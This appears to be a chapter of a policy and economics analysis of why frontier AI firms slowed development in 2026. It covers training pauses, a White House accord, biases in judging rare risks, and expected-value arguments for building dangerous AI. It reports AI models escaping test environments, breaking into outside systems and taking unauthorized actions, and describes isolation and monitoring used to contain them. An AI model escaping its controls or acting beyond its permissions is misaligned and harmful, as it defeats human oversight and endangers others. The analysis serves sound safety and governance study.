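OpenAI's own policy may have required it to pause development before it announced a pause. In July, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the break-in might have reached a risk category for which the policy required a temporary stop. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra had reached the policy's critical level for hacking ability, and restricted where the model could run.

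The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced the pause, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

OpenAI also released figures on its chip use, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed chips went to other models, increasing their allocation by 17.2 per cent. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

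The restriction worked in that it slowed the model OpenAI was worried about, but it left few chips idle. OpenAI's main loss was the delay to its strongest model, and how much that matters depends on what rivals do in the meantime. A firm that weighs losses against gains will find a pause easier to accept if it can move its chips to other work, because it loses less.

The September pause followed the failure of internet restrictions described earlier. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI said these requirements slowed its releases, and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra supports this.

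When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that after incidents of its own it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and suspended outside tests of those models' hacking ability. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because a company can stop part of its training without slowing its next release.

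Anthropic went further in its November announcement, postponing the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur reported that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and would now transfer more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

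A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if only a few months separate the leading American companies, as Amodei argued. But outsiders can't tell how firm the November date was or what the chips will be used for before January. The number of transferred staff is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people already did the work and how long the newcomers will stay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the essay that announced the delay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

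Anthropic has had more trouble keeping a promise about outside scrutiny. In September Amodei committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that by December both companies had let evaluators in, but neither was showing them everything an employee could see. It attributes this largely to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. A firm could easily have overlooked that concern when it made the promise, but it could also use it as an excuse to keep evaluators away from embarrassing material.

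### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, contains similar promises in 308 words. It says a company that trains frontier models should monitor their abilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems. The company should have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent outside evaluator to check them too, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text allows for its measures to become law later. President Trump called the accord morally binding.

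Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments and were among the six highest scorers.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role in the industry and allow the public to verify them. The accord does little of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own. A former government adviser told the Associated Press that the 2023 commitments at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders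 cheer Trump’s calls*). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

Signing may change very little for some firms. OpenAI already had an internal advisory group and a board committee for safety, and had agreed to admit outside evaluators. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

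### Why did the firms slow down?

The companies may simply have been reacting sensibly to new facts. OpenAI had relied on sealed test environments. After the July break-in showed that a capable model could get out of one, the company increased isolation and monitoring. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons. The other was that AI was speeding up the development of AI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

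The facts may not have been new, however. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security, argued that such an incident was bound to happen. If outsiders could foresee it, a developer with a good estimate of the risk would have isolated its models before July and learned little from the break-in. On this reading, the firms had misjudged the danger in June, and only that error made their behaviour in August reasonable.

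A vivid accident can also lead managers to take more precautions than the evidence warrants, because people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit called availability. If this explains the precautions, they should focus on the kind of accident everyone has just seen and weaken as the memory fades. OpenAI's precautions did focus on escaping models. Anthropic's November delay fits this explanation less well, because it came four months after the break-in, it covered theft of models as well as escape, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

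The companies may have been preparing for regulation, or trying to head it off. Government pressure was growing before July. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Before the break-in, Amodei was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for government power over risky models. A firm that expects strict rules gains by adopting them early, particularly if its rivals would find them harder to meet.

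A firm that slowed down only to avoid regulation should have relaxed after the President told the industry on 29 September to police itself. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced Anthropic's longest delay and called for compulsory testing and legal limits on the pace of development. Calling for new laws is an odd way to avoid regulation, though it makes more sense if Anthropic was looking ahead to the next administration.

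Some critics told the Associated Press that the calls for a slowdown seemed designed to win favour with investors before the companies sold shares. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the Hugging Face break-in showed how good the company's models were at cybersecurity, and some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged it. Fortune (2026) found no evidence that it had. Holmes, Drew and Efrati reported in *Why OpenAI’s Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees* that the break-in had alarmed OpenAI's own staff, who would have had no reason for alarm if they were in on a marketing stunt.

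The timing of Anthropic's delay doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading. A company hoping to impress investors with its caution would probably have announced the delay before selling them shares, whereas one afraid of deterring them would have waited. Amodei openly says that safety brings commercial rewards. He wrote that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". If he is right, evidence that caution helps Anthropic hire would not show that the caution is insincere.

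Decisions that companies expected to stay private would be better evidence. Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google's engineers knew in the spring and tightened their tests at once, that would suggest they learned from the facts. If they knew and changed nothing until the Hugging Face story broke, a vivid event or fear of the public reaction would be the better explanation. Budgets would also help distinguish these explanations. A firm that has revised its estimate of the risk should spend more even on dangers that have not yet made the news, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, while a firm concerned with appearances has little reason to.

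Anthropic's review in January will be a more public test. If its safeguards are still not good enough and a rival has just released a stronger model, extending the delay would cost the company customers, with no new accident to explain it and no law requiring it. If Anthropic extends it anyway, it will be much harder to argue that the company is acting for commercial reasons. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will need to see the safety targets it set in November to know whether it met them or changed them.

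## How do people misjudge rare disasters, and does it happen in AI firms?

The developer in the worked example knew the chance of an accident at every level of spending. Real developers have to guess, because the worst accidents they are trying to prevent have never happened. Psychologists who study such guesses have found that some habits of mind make a disaster seem less likely than it is, and others make it seem more likely.

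### Optimism about one's own chances

Someone with optimism bias can estimate the average risk correctly but underestimate their own. Trout distinguishes this from "myopia", which means underestimating the average risk.

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested whether optimism leads people into losing ventures. Players began each round with $10 and chose whether to enter a market that had room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. The successful entrants shared $50, with higher-ranked players getting more, and every other entrant lost $10. The entrants' combined profit therefore fell to zero when there were five too many of them. Chance decided the ranking in 12 rounds, and performance on puzzles or a quiz decided it in another 12. Players learned their rank only at the end, so they could not use it to adjust their choices between rounds.

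More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. They seem to have forgotten that their opponents had volunteered for the same reason. Players also forecast how many others would enter, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded from these forecasts that the entrants had mostly overrated themselves, and had not simply underestimated the number of competitors.

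The result is less secure than its fame suggests. Six of the eight original sessions had only male players. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the game with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of the effect. They found none in a second experiment, where the ranking depended on adding numbers. In other entry games, too many players chose markets where the task was easy, which drew them away from markets where it was hard. Excess entry may therefore be less likely among AI firms, because keeping a very capable model under control is not easy.

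Grieco and Hogarth offer a different explanation, that people like uncertain bets on subjects they feel they know well. Overconfidence played no part in the results of their experiment. If AI founders take risks for this reason, showing them better estimates of the risk would change little, because they never misjudged it.

Surveys of business owners give firmer evidence that founders are optimistic. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, questioned 2,994 Americans who had recently started or taken over a business. They found that 81 per cent put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, but only 39 per cent gave those odds to "any business like yours". A third (33 per cent) thought their own success was certain. Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 per cent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. Badly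 prepared owners were as hopeful as well-prepared ones.

Some of this optimism may be harmless. Selling a business is not necessarily a failure, and high-technology firms seem to survive more often than the shops that made up nearly half of the sample. The owners also answered after committing their money, and people tend to speak more favorably of a choice once they have made it.

Still, the gap between the two answers may help explain why some people warn that AI could be catastrophic while running companies that build it. They may judge the industry's risk realistically but underestimate their own lab's. Trout thinks technology founders are especially prone to this, partly because venture capitalists reward risky bets and very fast growth. But nobody has asked the heads of AI companies Cooper's two questions about catastrophic accidents, and people might build a technology they fear for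 other reasons.

The worked example shows how much such a mistake could matter. Suppose the developer believes its risk is a third of the true figure at every level of care. The last two columns show what it would believe its total yearly cost to be, first if it had to pay for all $50 billion of damage and then if it could lose only $10 billion.

| Care per year | True chance | Believed chance | Believed cost, all harm paid | Believed cost, $10bn at stake |
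|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | 0.67% | $333m | $67m |
| $50m | 1% | 0.33% | $217m | $83m |
| $150m | 0.6% | 0.2% | $250m | $170m |
| $400m | 0.4% | 0.13% | $467m | $413m |

A developer that would have to pay for all the damage from an accident spends $50 million on safety when it should spend $150 million. It would spend $150 million only if it expected to pay more than $75 billion for a $50 billion accident.

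If the developer can lose only $10 billion, it spends nothing, although it would have spent $50 million with accurate beliefs. The mistake raises its own true cost from $150 million to $200 million a year, and the total cost to society from $550 million to $1 billion. Correcting the estimate would save $450 million in total, but the developer would get only $50 million of that, so it has too little reason to pay for a second opinion.

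### Odds on paper and odds from experience

People who know the odds do not always act on them as expected value would suggest. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. A 1 per cent chance of losing $400 costs $4 on average, but the median student thought it as bad as losing $14 for certain. To summarise the choices, they fitted a formula for the weight that a probability p carries in a decision. For losses it is

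w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

When p is 0.01, the top of the fraction is about 0.042 and the bottom about 1.05, so the weight is just under 0.04. People act as though a 1 per cent chance of a loss were a 4 per cent chance. But they give likely losses too little weight.

A developer that weighted its chances this way would take more care than one that maximized expected value. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would spend $400 million a year, because it would treat a fall in risk from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent as a fall from 2.8 to 2.2 per cent. If it could lose only $10 billion, it would spend $150 million, the best amount for society, because its exaggerated fear would offset the damage it did not have to pay for.

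That calculation applies the formula outside the range its evidence supports. Tversky and Kahneman claim a fit only for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, and every risk in the worked example is smaller. They warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it. Their data are uneven even at 1 per cent. The median student thought a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 no worse than a sure loss of $3. Trout reviews research on insurance that finds a similar split, in which some people treat a tiny risk as zero and worriers are more likely to take notice of it. So the formula cannot predict whether a board that reads "one in a thousand" will overreact to the risk or ignore it.

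The students in that experiment read the odds, but managers learn about many risks by watching what happens. Learning this way can have the opposite effect, as Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave six gambles to 100 students in Israel. Half of the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money.

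In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the odds, 64 per cent took the sure loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Most of the second group chose the gamble, as if the large loss hardly counted.

The median student pressed only 15 times per problem, split between two buttons, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. Critics attribute the whole effect to this sampling error, arguing that the students reasoned well enough from unrepresentative samples. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) examines this objection.

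The dispute hardly matters for developers, because they also have small samples. A few years without a disaster cannot show whether a firm is careful or careless, and they are even weaker evidence if its next model can do things that earlier ones could not.

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the difference with vaccination. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, while few doctors have ever seen it happen, so parents and doctors may disagree even though both know the statistic. People in an AI company could disagree for a similar reason. A safety researcher who spends the week writing about catastrophic misuse knows the risk from descriptions, while a product manager knows it from a series of launches after which nothing terrible happened.

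A written warning should therefore make managers give more weight to a rare disaster, while a run of trouble-free releases should make them give it less. With repetition, experience can come to outweigh the warning. In one experiment, people who knew the odds preferred a sure loss of 1 to a one-in-20 chance of losing 20 at first, but came to prefer the gamble within five rounds of seeing the results. A safety framework that alarms managers when they adopt it may worry them much less by the fifth release.

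It may also matter whether people are warned before or after they have taken a risk without harm. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, had 62 students choose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but carried a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half the students read a warning about that loss before they began, and the others read it after 50 choices, along with a note that it had been true all along.

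Over the last 50 choices, when everyone had read the warning, the late-warned players pressed the risky button 19 per cent more often than those warned earlier. This comparison left out four players who had suffered the loss, and the difference in this experiment was statistically weak. The risky button paid more on average, so pressing it was not foolish, but the order in which people learn the same facts should not affect their choices. Barron and colleagues found the effect again in further experiments, including ones where players saw what both buttons would have paid.

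They also report that after American regulators put a severe warning on cisapride, a stomach drug, its use fell by 17 per cent among new patients and rose by 2 per cent among existing ones. The existing patients had some reason to think the drug suited them, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Experiments on warning labels by Harvey and others conflict with this evidence. They found that the amount of earlier experience made no difference, and that a warning could even increase risk-taking, possibly because it draws attention to a tempting option people had not considered. An AI lab has probably already considered releasing its product, so that effect may be weaker there.

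OpenAI's shrinking test periods are what we would expect if quiet releases wear down caution. Growing competition would have produced the same pattern.

### When a narrow escape reassures

Experience can include near misses as well as quiet years. After a near miss, the people involved have to decide whether it shows that the system is safe or dangerous.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations respond to near misses, asked people to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission failed in one, went well in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both above the manager whose mission failed. In another experiment, players steering a simulated Mars rover took more risk after hearing that earlier missions had come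 through the same danger unharmed.

Their later work found that people who think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur tend to take more risk afterwards, while those who think of it as a disaster that almost occurred tend to take more care.

The Hugging Face break-in fits both descriptions. OpenAI's pauses suggest that its managers came to see it as a disaster that almost happened. Knowing how its engineers interpreted the earlier warning signs would be more informative, because people can easily take a warning that leads to no harm as proof that the safeguards work.

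### What comes to mind

The psychologists who devised the weighting formula had also studied how people estimate frequencies without being given numbers. In a 1973 experiment, they read out lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners who judged whether a list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others. Those who chose wrongly had relied on availability, meaning they took the names that came to mind more easily to be more numerous.

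The same habit may have made AI companies more cautious after the break-ins of 2026, but managers have nothing to recall where there has been no accident. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, note that nobody can remember an event that wiped out humanity, so people may underrate dangers on that scale. They also predict that product teams will fix obvious harms before a launch but never set goals broad enough to catch the rest.

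If they are right, a developer could spend about the right amount on safety overall but spend it on the wrong risks. After a year of break-ins, it would be well protected against escaping models. But it might neglect a risk such as slowly losing control over the systems that do its research, because that would produce no single memorable event.

### Reasoning towards a launch

Participants in most of these experiments had nothing to gain from believing that the rare event would not happen, but a team that has spent a year on a model does. The team may engage in motivated reasoning, weighing the evidence so as to reach the conclusion it wants.

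In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same case file, about an injured motorcyclist who sued a driver for $100,000. One student represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining over a settlement, both predicted what the judge would award, and those representing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more on average. Among pairs who learned their sides before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. Both groups of pairs had the same interests by the time they bargained, so the difference must have arisen while they were reading.

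This can easily happen in a safety case, because the people who write one have to judge how far each piece of evidence supports the claim that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a case for the claim that a model could not give useful help to computer criminals. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. The paper calculates that 95 per cent confidence in all seven together requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each.

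If an impartial reader would be 97 per cent confident in each component, and the components are independent, the argument as a whole deserves only about 81 per cent confidence. A team that was 2.3 percentage points too generous on each component would report 95 per cent, even if nobody lied or made a mistake large enough to notice. Barrett and colleagues caution that their figures depend on the structure of the argument, and that separate lines of evidence for the same claim might make the argument stronger.

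The wording of the claim also gives a hopeful team room to reach the conclusion it wants. The safety case under study concludes that releasing the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and someone must decide what is unacceptable. The team must also decide when it has tested enough. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking a given danger requires, but frontier AI has no such standard. A team could easily rerun a worrying test to look for a fault in the method, accept a reassuring result straight away, and believe it had been thorough.

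Barrett and colleagues assume that developers have blind spots about their own systems. They recommend appointing challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case. They also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. Other people can reproduce these estimates, but the estimates may still be biased if the developer chose the evidence that the panel reads.

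The lawsuit experiments give some support to arguing the other side. When Babcock and colleagues asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. People could see the weak points once they had to look for them. But those students had to reach an agreement with an opponent of equal power, while a challenger inside a company can only object. Managers who want to launch may apply the same motivated reasoning to the challenger's report.

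### Do these mistakes survive inside a company?

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Hertwig's students could lose at most 64 cents in a single gamble. AI developers employ specialists, decide in committees and compete with one another, and any of these could correct an individual's errors.

Expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. Ben-David and colleagues asked the finance chiefs of top American companies for a range that had an 80 per cent chance of containing the stock market's return. According to *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), the actual return fell inside the range 33 per cent of the time. Nobody can predict the market well, but an expert who understood this would have given a wider range. The paper also cites a study in which diagnoses made with 88 per cent confidence were right 20 per cent of the time. Danková and Servátka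 mention research in which experts were more overconfident than novices, and other research in which experience reduced overconfidence.

Whether people get quick, regular feedback might explain some of that disagreement. AI companies get such feedback on everyday faults but not on catastrophes. Engineers who have learned to trust their judgement about ordinary bugs may trust it just as much about dangers where no one has ever corrected them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

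For evidence about managers, Trout relies partly on *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem's 2018 book on how companies cope with disruption. Trout concludes that the same biases affect firms and consumers, but that older firms in industries with past catastrophes tend to manage rare risks better. This suggests that frontier AI companies manage rare risks poorly, because their industry is young and has not had a major accident. But that is an inference from other industries, and some of these companies, such as Google and Microsoft, have decades of experience with other risks.

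Davies and Roy-Stang write about AI developers directly but did not test any. They collected biases from existing lists and dropped those for which they found less convincing evidence or no clear example relevant to AI safety. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it would find biases that could cause trouble in an AI lab even if none of them actually did. They propose experiments to test whether the biases do cause trouble.

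The companies' own record is stronger evidence, because four of them disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026. A failure at one company would prove little, since a firm that correctly puts a risk at 5 per cent will still see the accident one time in 20. Failures at four companies are harder to attribute to chance. But the companies use similar methods, so a single technical surprise might explain all the failures, and none of the companies has published the odds it gave beforehand.

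Committees correct errors that differ between members. If some members guess too high and others too low, their average will be better than most of the guesses. But averaging doesn't remove an error that members share. The leaders of an AI company are likely to share errors because they have seen the same releases pass without a disaster and often own stock in the company. Adding an outsider to the committee should therefore help more than adding another insider, even if the insider knows more about the model.

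Markets are good at correcting mistakes that soon cost money. In the worked example, the developer with $10 billion at stake that wrongly spends nothing on care saves $50 million a year compared with a rival that judges the risk accurately. It has about a 90 per cent chance of going five years without an accident, in which case it ends up $250 million ahead. Investors comparing the two firms at that point would probably conclude that the careless one was better managed.

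Competition may also favor the most mistaken firm, a problem economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder at an auction is often the person who most overestimated the object's value. Trout argues that, similarly, the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. As with the unilateralist's curse, this could happen even if the developers' estimates were right on average, because the most optimistic developer would still be the most willing to release.

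AI firms can also be too cautious. A board that has just read a frightening description of a remote risk may give it several times its proper weight, and a company may spend years guarding against a repeat of a vivid accident. Such caution does harm if it delays a useful medical system or ties up researchers who could be working on a more likely danger. An outsider who doesn't know the true risk cannot tell whether a firm that delays a model for six weeks has overreacted or is still doing too little.

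Firms could test how accurate their risk estimates are. Before each release, a developer could record the probability it gives to specific events, such as a model escaping its test environment within six months, and later check whether they happened. It would soon learn from the common events whether its staff tend to be optimistic. It couldn't check its forecasts of the rarest disasters this way before one happened, so it would have to judge them by how well it had predicted lesser accidents.

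## Can expected-value reasoning justify building AI that its makers think dangerous?

Some leaders and researchers at AI companies have publicly estimated the chance that AI leads to disaster. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He meant severe misuse, threats to human existence and the breakdown of social systems. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the chance of disaster at about 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

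None of the forecasters has measured the risk. Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent but says anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Yet Amodei, Musk and Hubinger all help build the technology. The usual justification is an expected-value argument that someone will build powerful AI whatever they do, so the world is safer if careful people are among the builders.

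### The argument for joining

Amodei thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers train, test and guard their models. A careful company could therefore lower those odds by building AI well, publishing its safety methods and arguing for good laws. He wrote in November 2026 that people often picture AI instead as a throw of dice, with fixed odds of disaster.

In September, Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued that refusing to build AI would either deny people such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

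OpenAI made a similar case in its 2018 charter, arguing that it had to work at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AI affected society. It also promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. That promise follows from the argument, because a developer has no safety reason to overtake a rival that is just as careful.

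Anthropic has made the argument to investors too. In its October 2026 prospectus, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) but presented the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's dangers (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also said it could not assure investors that it would achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

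The argument is easier to test in symbols. Write r_other for the chance of catastrophe if another developer leads the field, r_self for the chance if the newcomer leads, and q for the newcomer's chance of leading. Its arrival may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work, which adds d to the risk. If the newcomer stays out, the total risk is r_other. If it joins, the total is

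q × r_self + (1 − q) × r_other + d

Joining therefore lowers the total risk only if

q(r_other − r_self) > d

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent if another developer leads and 15 per cent if the newcomer does, and the newcomer has a 25 per cent chance of leading. Before counting any effect on the race, joining lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points, a quarter of the 5-point difference. If the newcomer's arrival also adds 2 points by speeding up the race, joining raises the total risk from 20 to 20.75 per cent.

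The table shows how much risk the newcomer could add by speeding up the race before its arrival did net harm.

| Chance of leading | 1-point safety advantage | 5-point safety advantage | 10-point safety advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 25% | 0.25 points | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points |

This test depends on the difference between the two risks, not on their overall level. If they were 60 and 55 per cent, the gain would still be 1.25 points. The published estimates cover only total risk, so Amodei's 25 per cent figure doesn't show whether founding Anthropic was justified. A critic who calls it absurd to build something with a 25 per cent chance of ending badly is not addressing his argument, and neither is a supporter who cites the figure as proof of how much the world needs a careful developer.

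### Can anyone estimate the inputs?

AI founders probably overestimate q if they resemble the business owners who rated their own chances well above those of similar firms. If the newcomer's true chance of leading is 10 per cent, the gain in the example falls from 1.25 points to 0.5.

The comparison with other developers is harder, because r_other depends on who would have led if the newcomer had stayed out. A careful lab does much more good by overtaking a reckless lab than by overtaking another careful one. The newcomer may also hire people who would have made its rivals safer. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they said they left to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. If losing people like them made a future led by others 1 point more dangerous, that would cancel 0.75 points of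 the 1.25-point gain.

Nearly every new developer has claimed a safety advantage. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI, arguing that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer. If we compare each lab's risk with the average of the others, the differences must add up to zero. Four labs out of five could be safer than average if the fifth were much worse, but if all five believe they are, at least one is wrong. A lab's confidence in its own care is therefore weak evidence that it is more careful than the rest.

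Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reported that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but called Anthropic a "most responsible player". Both could be right, because a company can be the safest in its industry and still add more risk by racing than it removes by being careful.

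Amodei concedes that this tension is real. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He did not estimate by how much, but his views on slowing down suggest a way to estimate how much would be too much. He believes that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose each extra year reduces the risk by 5 points. The newcomer in the example then does net harm if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than three months. If each year reduces the risk by 10 points, the limit is about six and a half weeks.

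Anthropic has probably sped up the field by at least six weeks since 2021, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. It has trained leading models, attracted huge investments and given its rivals a reason to hurry. But chips are scarce, and if a newcomer mostly buys chips that its rivals would otherwise have used, it may speed up the field only a little.

All these estimates come from people who benefit if the conclusion is to join. Motivated reasoning could change the result substantially without distorting any one estimate very much. If an impartial judge would put the chance of leading at 15 per cent and the safety advantage at 2 points, the expected gain is 0.3 points. A founder who puts them at 25 per cent and 5 points gets 1.25 points, about four times as much, and nobody could show that either of the founder's numbers was unreasonable.

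### Why honest estimates can still go wrong

Even people with no stake in the answer face the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a well-meaning group decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named and analysed it in a 2016 paper.

Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to start a project that would do harm. Their errors in estimating its value are independent and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation equal to the size of the harm. Each lab then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile, but the chance that at least one lab makes this mistake and goes ahead is 58 per cent. If the project needed the support of at least three of the five labs, the chance of it going ahead would fall to 3 per cent.

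Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that the members share their evidence before anyone acts, or agree to follow the majority. They also suggested that a member who can't consult the others treat their restraint as evidence that the step is a mistake. For an AI founder, this means discounting a favourable estimate in proportion to how many capable people have looked at the same project and declined.

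The 58 per cent figure depends on the labs making independent mistakes. But labs read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are probably similar. If they all made exactly the same error, five labs would be no more dangerous than one.

The curse also applies best to whoever acts first. Once one company is building powerful AI, the next faces a different decision, because staying out no longer prevents the technology from arriving. Suppose the first developer creates a 20 per cent risk, and four later ones each reduce it by a quarter of a percentage point. Each of the four was right to join, but the world still faces a 19 per cent risk that it did not face before the first developer began.

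The claim that others will build AI anyway may be true for each company taken separately, but it is less of an excuse than it appears, because the companies make it true for one another. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei set out the dangers of powerful AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with much of the essay but complained that Amodei ruled out most costly remedies by arguing that others would go ahead regardless.

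### What the firm counts

The inequality measures risk to everyone, but a firm also counts its profits. Suppose a firm has a 25 per cent chance of leading an industry whose leader will earn $1 trillion. Joining the industry is worth $250 billion to the firm's owners on average, before costs. If joining also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage by 1 percentage point, it adds $1 trillion to the world's expected losses. Most of that loss would fall on other people, so the owners would still want to join.

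Extinction is an unusual externality because it would kill the company's owners too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, though not as strong as society's. Some people would accept a 1% risk of their own death for a chance at great wealth or at curing cancer. But a founder who makes that trade also imposes the risk on about 8 billion other people, who have no share in the company and no say in the decision.

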